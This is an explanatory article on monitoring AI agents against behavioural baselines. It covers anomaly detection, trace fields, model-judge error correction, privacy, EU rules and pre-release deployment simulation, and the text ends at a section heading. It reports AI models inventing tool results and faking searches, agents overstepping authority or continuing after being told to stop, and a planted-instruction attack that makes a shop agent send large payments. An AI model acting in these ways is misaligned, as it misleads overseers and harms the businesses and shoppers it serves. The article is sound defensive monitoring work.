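# Monitoring AI agents against a baseline: per interaction, per customer and over time

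## What it means to monitor an agent against a baseline

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks in several steps by calling tools such as search, databases or payment systems. Unlike a chatbot that only produces text to answer questions, an agent that handles complaints for a shop can look up the order, read the returns policy, issue a refund and write to the shopper. In its summary of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that six cybersecurity agencies in five countries wrote together, the law firm Reed Smith says each agent has a language model, inputs, tools, permissions, outside data sources, memory and outputs. A fault in any of them can lead to a wrong action, which is often harder to undo than a wrong sentence.

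Operators therefore record what their agents do. A trace is the ordered record of what an agent received, which tools it called, what the tools returned and what the agent answered. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) uses a simpler formal version: a sequence of tool calls (c₁, c₂, …, cₖ), each consisting of a tool's name and the arguments passed to it, followed by a final response in natural language. A session is one interaction from the first request to the end of the task, and it is the smallest unit that a monitor judges as a whole. The customer is the account or organisation on whose behalf a set of sessions runs, which for the complaints agent is the shop rather than the shopper.

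To monitor an agent against a baseline, the operator first measures how the agent normally behaves, including how much its behaviour varies by chance. These measurements are the baseline. The operator then measures the same things while the agent is in use and investigates any deviation, meaning a difference from the baseline that is larger than chance would readily explain. A deviation may mean that the agent has developed a fault or that somebody is manipulating it, but it may also have an ordinary cause, such as a shop sale that leads more customers than usual to return items.

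### Known bad patterns and departures from normal

The method comes from computer security. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (Radack, 2007) defines intrusion detection as monitoring the events in a computer system or network and analysing them for signs of possible incidents, which are violations of security rules or imminent threats of violation. Radack adds that many incidents are not malicious, such as when a user mistypes an address and tries to connect to the wrong machine.

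Software can look for these signs in two ways. Signature detection compares events with a list of known bad patterns, such as a file that matches a known virus. It is quick and takes little computing power, but it finds only what somebody has already described. Anomaly detection flags departures from a profile of normal activity, so it can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but it also flags harmless activity that is merely new. For the complaints agent, signature detection could flag any refund larger than the price of the order, while anomaly detection could compare this week's number of refunds with the usual weekly number. Most operators will want both, and they need a baseline for anomaly detection.

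### From user profiles to agent profiles

Dorothy Denning's "An Intrusion-Detection Model" (1987) gave anomaly detection its classic form. Denning hypothesized that exploiting a weakness in a system requires using the system abnormally, and that the abnormal use will show in the system's records. In her model, subjects, normally users, act on objects such as files and programs. Each audit record contains the subject, the action, the object, the time, the resources used and any errors. The system uses these records to build profiles, each describing how a subject usually behaves towards an object, such as how often a user logs in or how much processor time a program takes. When new activity falls outside a profile, the system writes an anomaly record containing the event, the time and the profile.

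One of Denning's tests keeps the mean and standard deviation of a quantity and flags any new value more than d standard deviations from the mean. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at most 1/d² of values lie that far out, whatever the shape of the distribution. For d = 4, that limit is 6.25%, but if the values follow a bell curve, fewer than one in 10,000 lie that far out. The same threshold can therefore produce many false alarms or almost none, depending on how the quantity varies, so a baseline has to include the spread as well as the average.

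A profile can describe a group or a whole system as well as a single user. SRI's later system, NIDES, learned what was normal for users, groups, remote machines and the system as a whole. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, *NADIR* (Hochberg, Jackson and colleagues) summarised activity in weekly profiles of each user and of the entire network, and checked them against rules that experts had written.

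In the 2010s the idea became a class of commercial product, which the market-research firm Gartner named user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) in 2015. The "entities" are machines, applications and data stores. *Market Guide for User and Entity Behavior Analytics* (Sadowski, Litan and colleagues, 2018) describes products that compare each user or entity with its own past and with its peers. The guide recommends that buyers allow at least 30 days for a trial, partly to give the software time to build its baselines. It also warns that system administrators and developers often work too irregularly for a profile to help much, and that a user who behaves badly from the start gets a baseline in which the bad behaviour is normal.

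Security companies have since applied the approach to agents. Exabeam introduced analytics for agent behaviour in September 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Exabeam helps teams assess their security posture around AI usage* (2026). In *Bringing agents into the picture*, Hunt, writing as product chief of the rival firm Securonix, gives the example of an agent that reads a few internal documents and writes summaries for one team. If it suddenly fetches far more data from unfamiliar places, the change deserves a look even if its permissions allow every step. Academic researchers have taken the same approach. *TraceAegis* (2025), which proposes a way to detect anomalies in agents, traces them to the user's instructions and the responses of the tools that the agent calls.

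The most detailed specification so far is *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026). It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Sharif is its only author, and the task force has not adopted it. (Securonix uses the same acronym for a different thing, "Agent and Entity Behaviour Analytics".) Under Sharif's proposal, every action of an agent would produce a signed record. From these records, the monitoring system would build a baseline for each agent and each group of similar agents, including the rate of events, the mix of tools, the cost per task and how concentrated payments are on a few recipients. It would compare new behaviour with both the last 24 hours and a 90-day reference, because a slow change can look normal when compared only with the previous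 day.

Sharif's worked example is an online-shop agent that makes 95% of its payments through one payment service, typically for around $40, and produces about eight events a minute. An attacker plants instructions that make it send 15 payments of $5,000 to a new recipient through a different service in 30 seconds. The choice of service alone would be weak evidence, since one normal payment in twenty also goes through another service. Combined with the new recipient and a rate nearly four times the usual, it becomes strong evidence. But the attack is crude and the numbers are invented. The draft reports no trial on real agents, and Sharif concedes that the method cannot detect harmful behaviour that has always been part of the baseline.

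*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that detecting drift, a gradual or lasting change in behaviour, requires baselines that persist between sessions, which current frameworks for deploying agents do not keep. IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining ‘normal’ agent behavior* reports on a survey of 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, in which 43.6% had difficulty defining normal agent behaviour. The survey comes from Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural monitoring, so the figure is best taken as a rough indication.

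### What carries over from people to agents

Much of Denning's scheme transfers easily to agents. The subject is now the agent acting for a particular customer, the objects are orders and payment accounts, and traces replace audit records. Comparison with peers also transfers, but much of what made people's profiles informative does not.

In TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, a security officer at Exabeam points out that activity at 3 am may be a warning sign in an employee's account but means little in an agent's, and that an agent may legitimately contact dozens of services within seconds. Sharif puts agents' event rates at ten to a thousand times those of human users. At these rates, a baseline that would take months to build for one employee may take days for a busy agent, but a fault can also do a great deal of damage before anyone reads an alert.

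Agents also vary when nothing around them has changed. Yagubyan ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, 1,140 runs, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input. Any variation therefore came from the models. Yagubyan compared two runs by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence of tool names into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence and subtracting the result from 1. This similarity score averaged 0.87. Overlap in the arguments averaged only 0.69, and fewer than 5% of final answers matched word for word. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, but *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) also found variation in 8,000 runs of four models, some of them newer. The average number of different action sequences produced from identical inputs ranged from 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for the older Llama 3.1 70B. The baseline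 has to describe a range of normal runs, because a monitor that required every run to match a reference trace would raise frequent false alarms.

In Yagubyan's tests, conditions with highly similar tool sequences produced correct results 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the others. Variation in the arguments had no significant relation to success, and Yagubyan calls it benign. That is plausible for search phrases and date formats, but in a refund the argument is the amount of money, so an agent can call the usual tools in the usual order and still pay out too much.

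An agent's behaviour can also change suddenly, whereas an employee's habits mostly shift slowly and a whole workforce does not change them overnight. When an operator or a model's provider replaces the model, edits the instructions or alters a tool, every later session can differ, for all customers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes two such cases. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although repeating a question to a single version produced a different answer only 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart and under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

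Sharif proposes requiring a signed record of each deployment change, so that an abrupt shift without a preceding record raises an alert. This helps with changes the operator makes, but *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that deployed models often change without explicit notice to users. An operator cannot log a change that nobody has announced. According to *Recursive Governance* (2026), an outdated baseline can produce spurious alarms or a false sense of coverage. The paper proposes suspending the agent until a new baseline is ready, which would seriously disrupt a service that customers use every day.

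A lighter check is to put the same requests to the old and the new version. *RADE* (2026) defines a drift statistic for this purpose,

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)],

the probability that version t and version t+1 choose different outcomes, such as answering, abstaining or passing the case to a person, for a request x. A value above zero is no proof of a fault, since the update may be an improvement. It picks out the requests that somebody should inspect. If both versions grant a refund and the new one pays twice as much, D stays at zero, so the operator has to check amounts separately.

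### Resolution, and an agent that issues refunds

Every comparison with a baseline needs a scope, which may be a session, a customer or the whole deployment, and a window, which is the period over which the operator sums the data. Together, scope and window make up the resolution of the comparison. For example, NADIR's weekly profiles of a single user and of the network had the same window but different scopes.

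Take an invented support agent that can issue refunds. It serves 200 companies, each with about 250 sessions a week, or 50,000 sessions in all. In 0.40% of sessions it issues a refund that the company's policy does not allow, for instance because the return period has passed. Somebody has to establish that, either a person or a model judge, a language model that reads the trace and labels it according to written criteria. At different resolutions the same behaviour looks like this:

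| Scope | Window | Sessions | Out-of-policy refunds expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | Its own length | 1 | 0.004 |
| One company | One week | 250 | 1 |
| One company | Four weeks | 1,000 | 4 |
| Whole deployment | One day | about 7,100 | about 29 |
| Whole deployment | One week | 50,000 | 200 |

If one company's settings go wrong and its rate of bad refunds rises tenfold, to 4%, it will have about ten bad refunds a week instead of one, which is obvious in its own record. The deployment's total rises only from 200 to 209, which is hard to notice because chance alone moves that total by about 14 in a typical week. If a new model version instead raises the rate from 0.40% to 0.50% everywhere, the average company goes from 1 bad refund a week to 1.25, which nobody could notice, but the total rises by 50. A single absurd refund of $50,000 adds one to either count, so only a check of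 that session will find it.

The total can also change because of a mix shift, where the agent handles each kind of case as it did before but gets them in different proportions. If companies with complicated return policies join, or many customers return unwanted presents in January, the agent gets more of the cases it handles badly and its average worsens.

A monitor's usefulness depends on its false-alarm rate and the fault's base rate, as well as on its ability to detect the fault. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that the monitor flags. The base rate is how common the fault is among all cases examined, here one session in 250. Because good sessions greatly outnumber bad ones, even a small false-alarm rate can produce enough false alarms to hide the real faults. For this reason, Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion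 Detection*, called false alarms the limiting factor in intrusion detection.

Detection delay is the time from the start of a fault to the alert. A longer window gives steadier counts but usually a longer delay. If the refund agent goes wrong on a Wednesday morning and the operator compares totals every Sunday night, the first total includes two days of normal behaviour, which dilute the change. The first weekly total that covers only faulty sessions comes twelve days and more than 85,000 sessions after the fault began.

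## Deciding what to record and who may see it

An operator can only compare what it has recorded. If September's traces do not include the return policy the agent was reading, the operator cannot tell in December whether a policy change explains a rise in refunds. So the operator has to choose which fields to record before it measures a baseline, and there are few standards for this choice.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and three workshops. The workshops, held in 2025, brought together about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Rao and colleagues list setting performance baselines and thresholds as a gap, meaning a subject that has had too little attention. Participants asked whether anybody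 had established baselines, and wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. One said it was often unclear what exactly to monitor and how. The workshops were not surveys, so these remarks do not show how many organisations lack a baseline.

### The fields of a trace

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines how programs should record their own operation, provides the nearest thing to a common format. Its basic unit is the span, the record of one operation with its start and end time. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows a span for the agent's whole run that contains a span for each model call and each tool call. When the support agent handles a return, the outer span might contain three tool spans, for looking up the order, reading the policy and paying the refund, with model calls in between.

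OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the attributes, which is the project's word for fields. The table sets the relevant ones against what later comparisons need.

| What to record | OpenTelemetry attribute | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Session | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Gathering all steps of one interaction |
| Customer | None | Comparing a company with its own past and with others |
| Agent and its version | `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | Separating one release from the next |
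| Model | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` | Dating a change of model |
| Instructions and tools | `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | Dating a change in either |
| Task type | None | Telling a mix shift from a change in behaviour |
| Tool calls | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Counts and rule checks |
| Outcome | `error.type` for technical errors, `gen_ai.evaluation.score.label` for a judge's label; none for the business result | Measuring the fault itself |
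| Cost | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens`; none for money | Spotting waste and loops |
| Time | Start and end of each span | Assigning sessions to windows |

The operator has to add the missing fields itself. Without a customer field, the data from the support agent's 200 companies merges into one total. The task type should come from the shopper's request, not from what the agent went on to do. If the operator defines a "refund case" as any session in which the agent paid a refund, an agent that starts paying refunds too readily will appear to be getting more refund cases, and the fault will look like a mix shift. The business result often arrives late, for example when a company reverses a refund two weeks afterwards, so the trace needs an order number or similar key that lets the operator attach the result.

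Versions are also easy to get wrong. The conventions distinguish the model that the operator requested, such as `gpt-4`, from the one that responded, such as `gpt-4-0613`. Recording both shows when a provider has moved a general name to a new dated version, but not when the provider has changed a model and kept its name. Instructions and tool definitions can be long, and OpenTelemetry advises against recording the optional parts of tool definitions by default. It takes less space to store one copy of each version and put only a hash in the trace, which is a short code computed from the text that changes whenever the text does. The return policy also needs stored copies and a hash, because OpenTelemetry has an attribute for the data source an agent consulted but not for the version of the document it found there.

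The total for input tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) already includes those the provider had cached, and the output total includes those the model used for reasoning, so adding these figures to the totals counts them twice. The support agent's tokens will cost little compared with the money it pays out, so the amount of each refund should be recorded in a separate field.

OpenTelemetry's generative-AI conventions are still changing. In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository so that they could develop at their own pace. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a page from the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that they still had the status "Development" and that the new repository had made no official release by 21 August. Some names have already changed. For example, `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens` is now `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, and a monitor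 that kept adding up the old attribute after an upgrade would show token use falling to zero. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, existing software should keep producing the older names unless the operator opts in to the new ones, so two parts of one system can easily use different names for the same attribute. The operator should record which version of the conventions each trace follows and translate old names before comparing traces.

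A trace can follow the conventions and still not be useful. For the span that covers an agent's run, the conventions always require only the type of operation and the model's provider. They require the agent's version and the conversation's identifier only when these are available. Automatic recording can also miss tool calls when the application's own code runs the tools, as it often does. If it misses a call to the refund tool, the trace won't show that the session included a refund.

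### Leaving out the content

By default, a trace that follows OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* records that the refund tool ran and how long it took, but not how much it paid or for which order. The conventions make a tool's arguments and results optional, and say that software should not capture instructions, user messages or model outputs unless the operator asks for them, because they are sensitive and often large. A default trace can be used to count refunds, but not to check whether any of them broke the policy.

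OpenTelemetry describes how an operator can record no content, record it directly in the spans, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference in the span. It describes recording in the spans as suitable for uses such as testing before release. It recommends separate storage for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, since that storage can have its own access controls. If an operator records content during testing but keeps the default of recording none after release, its baseline will include measures that it cannot compute in production. It could avoid this by recording a few values derived from the content, such as the refund's amount, the order's date and the policy version, in separate fields during both testing and production. It could then store the conversation elsewhere or not keep it.

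Many operators also save money by keeping only a sample of traces. A sample is still enough to estimate a total over 50,000 sessions well. But if the operator keeps one trace in ten, it has only about 25 of each company's 250 weekly sessions, and it records the one bad refund expected each week only about once in ten weeks. As a partial remedy, OpenTelemetry provides for a routine that uploads content even when sampling drops the span.

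### Counts, rule checks and model judges

The operator can compute three kinds of measure from these fields. The simplest are counts, such as the number of tool calls, customer records opened or cases passed to a person. Counts take almost no effort to compute, two people counting the same traces get the same number, and most counts need no content. If an agent that usually opens three records per session suddenly opens 300, the change will stand out. But counts measure only activity, so a refund outside the policy adds one to the count just as a proper refund does. Workshop participants quoted by Rao and colleagues named the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get, as a hazard of monitoring. A dashboard of counts encourages this habit. The participants also named Goodhart's law, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.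 For example, a team whose bonus depends on a low number of escalations may tune the agent to keep cases that it ought to hand over.

Rule checks test recorded values against a written condition, for example that no more than 30 days have passed since delivery. A rule always returns the same answer for the same trace, and anyone can verify it. Rule checks take preparation because the operator needs the arguments of the refund call, the order data and, for the support agent, 200 companies' policies in a form that a program can apply. Rules also handle exceptions badly. A policy may allow late returns if the goods arrived damaged, and determining that requires interpreting what the shopper wrote.

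A model judge can read the shopper's message and decide whether it describes damage. It can also apply criteria that nobody has managed to turn into a rule, such as whether the agent explained a refusal fairly. It needs the fullest data of the three, costs money for every session it reads, and makes mistakes. Updating the judge can change the mistakes it makes, which would look like a change in the agent. OpenTelemetry has attributes for an evaluation's name, score, label and explanation, but none for the judge's version, so the operator has to record the judge's model and criteria separately.

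For the support agent, a sensible division is to use rules for every refund that can be decided from the order data and send the judge only the cases that depend on the conversation. Counts can cover all interactions.

### How a judge's errors distort a rare rate

A judge's sensitivity is the share of bad sessions it labels bad. Its specificity is the share of good sessions it labels good, or 1 minus the false-alarm rate. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5% reads all 50,000 weekly sessions, 200 of which contain an out-of-policy refund. It correctly flags 180 of those 200 sessions and wrongly flags 249 (0.5%) of the 49,800 good ones. It therefore reports 429 bad sessions, a rate of 0.86% instead of the true 0.40%, and 58% of its flags are wrong.

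In general, if p is the true rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the judge will on average report

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p).

Here that is 0.90 × 0.0040 + 0.005 × 0.9960 = 0.00858. Solving the equation for p gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1) = (0.00858 − 0.005) / 0.895 = 0.0040.

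The correction recovers the true rate of 0.40%, but the false alarms still make the estimate less precise. If a new model version raises the true rate to 0.50%, a perfect judge would flag 50 more bad sessions a week, about three and a half times the usual chance variation of 14. The imperfect judge flags about 45 more, and the chance variation in its larger total is about 21. The increase is then only a little over twice the chance variation, so the operator may need several weeks of data to be sure it is real.

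The correction is also only as accurate as the two numbers that go into it, and for rare faults its accuracy depends almost entirely on the specificity. Suppose that people check the judge against 1,000 good sessions. At a specificity of 99.5% they should find five false alarms, but by chance they might find one or nine. If they found one, they would estimate the specificity at 99.9% and the corrected rate at 0.84% instead of 0.40%. If they found nine, the corrected rate would be slightly below zero, which is impossible. The specificity can also change. If a new company's policy confuses the judge and the specificity falls from 99.5% to 99.2%, an operator who still uses the old figure will see the corrected rate rise from 0.40% to 0.73%, although the agent has not changed.

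It is often easier to have people read the sessions the judge has flagged. In the example, they would read 429 sessions a week and confirm 180. Dividing by the sensitivity gives 180 / 0.90 = 200, the right answer, without needing the specificity. An error in the sensitivity matters much less, since using 85% would give an estimate of 212. Operators still have to estimate the sensitivity, and a random sample of 25,000 sessions would contain only about 100 bad ones. They can test the judge on invented violations instead, though these may be easier to spot than real ones. Reliable labels are scarce in general, and a paper that Rao and colleagues quote describes true labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

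The formula is unreliable for a single company because the judge flags only about two of its 250 weekly sessions, and one of those is typically a false alarm. In more than a third of weeks, the judge will flag one session or none, and the corrected rate will be negative. At that scale, the operator should correct only totals over longer periods or look at the flagged sessions directly. A tenfold rise at one company would still show in its uncorrected flags.

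### Who holds which data

Several organisations handle each of the support agent's sessions, and none of them sees everything. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines the deployer as the organisation that runs a system and serves it to users. The deployer can see all of the agent's inputs and outputs, whereas a tool's provider sees only the requests that reach that tool.

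The company that developed the underlying model processes requests from many businesses, so it might notice that a new version approves refunds more readily across all of them, or that one account keeps testing the limits of its safeguards. But it knows a shop's return policy only if the request includes it, and it never learns that the shop reversed the refund two weeks later. The deployer, here the operator of the support agent, has the policies, the versions and many of the outcomes, but only for its own 200 companies. If refunds rise across all of them, it cannot tell whether they have also risen at other businesses that use the same model. The payment service has the amounts and recipients from many agents but none of the conversations.

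Each organisation could fill some of the gaps by asking the others, but Rao and colleagues found that this rarely works smoothly. Some obstacles are commercial, since much of the information is proprietary, and others are legal. According to one paper they reviewed, logs may contain personal data that a company cannot share without consent, and the company may also have promised its business clients not to share them. Identifiers can help without much data sharing. Chan and colleagues propose attaching an identifier to an agent's requests so that a tool provider knows which agent it is dealing with. If the support agent also passes its session number to the payment service, the two firms can later match a disputed payment to the right trace without exchanging the rest of their records.

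Some contracts rule out reviewing past interactions. Chan and colleagues reported in 2024 that cloud providers were offering certain clients access to language models without logging, although Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. Under OpenAI's Zero Data Retention, the company does not keep an eligible client's prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) names one exception, images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. Anthropic has a 30-day retention policy, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026).

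If a model developer does not retain sessions and discovers a new kind of fault in October, it cannot search September's sessions for earlier cases. It also cannot run an improved judge over old traces to recompute a baseline. The operator can still do both if it has kept its own records and has not promised the companies it serves that it won't retain their data.

### The privacy objection to stored logs

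A complete trace of the support agent contains names, addresses, purchases and anything else shoppers mention, such as an illness that explains a late return. Chan and colleagues point out that if agents take over a wide range of people's activities, information about the agents is also information about the people. This information may even be easier to collect, because so much activity passes through a few deployers. Chan and colleagues warn that deployers or governments could abuse it for surveillance. Removing names is not enough to protect shoppers' privacy. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activity can identify a user even when the identifier does not. They also cite a study of chat logs in which automatic detectors for personal information missed much of the sensitive material.

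The operator can check sessions as they happen and store nothing. Chan and colleagues compare this to a messaging service that deletes harmful messages automatically but keeps no chat logs. The method suits clear rules, such as spending limits or a ban on certain tools. However, it can find only what the operator already knows how to recognise, and Chan and colleagues note that logs may have to be kept after the agent itself is gone if its effects are slow to appear. A useful middle course for baseline monitoring is to run the rules and the judge during the session, save the results and discard the conversation. The operator keeps its weekly rates, and the 90-day reference that Sharif proposes would need no message older than a day. But if the judge turns out to have misread one company's policy since July, nobody can judge those sessions again to correct the record.

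Aggregating records can also protect privacy. Chan and colleagues distinguish how detailed the records are (summary statistics, records stripped of identity, or identifiable records) from how many of them somebody may see, and argue that each party should get the minimum that its legitimate purpose requires. For summary statistics they mention differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to a figure to conceal whether any one record contributed to it. Noise of one or two refunds would barely affect the deployment's weekly total of 200, but it would swamp a company's weekly total of one. This strongest form of protection therefore distorts figures most for single customers, whose profiles raise privacy questions of their own. Totals also hide individual failures, so somebody will need access to some identifiable sessions. Chan and colleagues suggest granting it on request, for a compelling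 reason or with an outside adjudicator's approval.

In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a third approach, Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI's earlier checks for clients with zero retention looked at each interaction separately. The company argues that this misses some serious risks, such as a person who probes the safeguards repeatedly or spreads an attack over several accounts, or an agent that carries on after being told to stop. Under the new system, the content stays on infrastructure that the client controls or, in an option still under development at the time, in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that only the client holds. Automated systems process it there. If they detect a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity, while the client gets the full alert and can share the content, for instance to appeal.

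If it works as OpenAI describes, the system removes much of the conflict between privacy and monitoring across sessions. But the announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and it does not explain how the automated processing keeps content from OpenAI's staff in the zero-retention case. OpenAI was testing the system with early clients and planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical paper in September. False alarms are also harder to study under this arrangement, because a developer that sees only a category and a severity cannot read the flagged sessions to find out how many were innocent, and depends on clients to tell it. The system is aimed at misuse and at agents that overstep their authority, so an operator that wants to know whether refunds follow 200 different policies will still need its own traces.

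Ordinary access controls can solve much of that operator's problem. Engineers who watch for drift need the counts, the versions and the judge's labels, but not the conversations. A small group of reviewers can open the sessions that a rule or the judge has flagged, and each company can see only its own sessions. The operator can delete conversations after a few weeks and keep the numerical fields for much longer.

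### What Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will make this kind of data collection compulsory for some AI systems. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market, to set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the risks. The provider must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The data may come from deployers or other sources. The technical documentation must include a written monitoring plan. Article 12 also requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Neither article prescribes a baseline, a threshold for deviations or a list of fields like the one above.

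These duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*, citing a Council announcement of 29 June 2026).

Many operators will never come under Article 72. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product covered by certain EU product laws, or if its purpose falls within one of eight listed areas, such as access to education and vocational training. An agent that handles shoe refunds probably meets neither condition, while one that decides who gets a place on a training course probably meets the second.

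The provider of such a course-admissions agent would need performance data from the colleges that use it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers. If the provider has promised the colleges not to keep traces, it could agree with them on a set of measures. Each college would then compute the rates from its own records, and the provider would collect only the totals.

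## Measuring the baseline before release

Once an operator has decided what to record, it can measure how a new version of its agent behaves before customers depend on it. The operator can write test tasks for the new version, replay past sessions with it, run it alongside the current version without acting on its decisions, or give it a small share of the real work. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a recommendation to take agents through stages much like these, with criteria for returning to the old version. The later stages resemble real use more closely, but mistakes in them have worse consequences.

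### Test suites

A test suite is a fixed set of tasks with known correct outcomes. For the support agent, one task might be a customer's request to return shoes 45 days after delivery, when the company allows returns within 30 days. The test would use an invented order database and a payment tool that moves no money.

Suites are good for comparing two versions because both face the same tasks, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, compared a language model before and after further training on simulated business tasks. Its success rate in banking support rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. The standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) was at least 3 points for each rate but only 1.2 points for the gain.

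A test suite's failure rate is a poor predictor of the failure rate in use. Test writers choose difficult or important tasks, and they can only test for faults they have thought of. If disputed returns make up half the suite but only a tenth of real sessions, the suite will probably overstate the support agent's failure rate.

### Replaying past traffic

Replay takes its tasks from real use. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a form of it that they call deployment simulation. It has five steps:

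1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close to real use as possible.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the judge's instructions for each kind, and measure how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
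5. After release, apply the same judge and instructions to real conversations with the new model. Check whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the expected direction, and how close the forecast was.

For an operator, the fourth step produces the baseline and the fifth is the first comparison with it.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts and conversations with attached files. They used a model judge to check for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as harassment, and the other nine covered mostly dishonest or evasive behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results. They made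 the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. They fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes but after the release, because they had improved the simulation in the meantime.

Across the resulting 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and outcome was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for a rare behaviour as for a common one. This is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems, because GPT-5.4's rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies and most categories stayed roughly as rare or as common as before. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for simply reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

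The simulation did better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. Of 13 changes in disallowed-content rates by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 (92%), while the hard prompts indicated it correctly for 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where no model version failed on any of the prompts, so they could not show a change. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right about the direction of 84% of changes of that size. One of its best forecasts was for false statements about tools. It predicted 198 per 100,000 replies under GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 207, up from 65 under GPT-5.2.

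### Where the forecasts failed

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, so the forecast was 21 times too low. If they had used GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the forecast, it would have been only about three times too low. An automated audit would have discovered this behaviour before GPT-5.1 came out, so researchers could find the fault through simulation and still badly misjudge how common it would be.

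Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Large errors remained even when the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue its own past conversations, which kept the model and the traffic the same. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the environments had matched. They suspect the main cause was a difference in the software that generated the replies, which they have since addressed.

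The forecasts were also no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same. For GPT-5.4, the simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average. It scored better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and in only 3 of the other 9. An operator doesn't know beforehand which rates will change, so it can't choose the better method for each. But it can replay the same sessions with both the old and the new version. Errors in the simulated environment that affect both versions equally then tend to cancel out, and a large difference between the two is a good reason to read the sessions that produced it.

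The last problem, which affects any baseline, is that rates vary from week to week. In a typical category, the rate varied more between weeks under a single model than it changed from one model to the next, although the largest changes were between models. Some of the weekly variation may come from OpenAI's adjustments, such as edits to the model's instructions. Still, an operator that measures for only one week may mistake an unusual week for normal behaviour. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling the most recent traffic to reduce errors from changes in use, while a longer period protects better against seasonal effects. A shop that expects many returns in January may also want to replay some sessions from the previous January.

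### Replaying sessions that use tools

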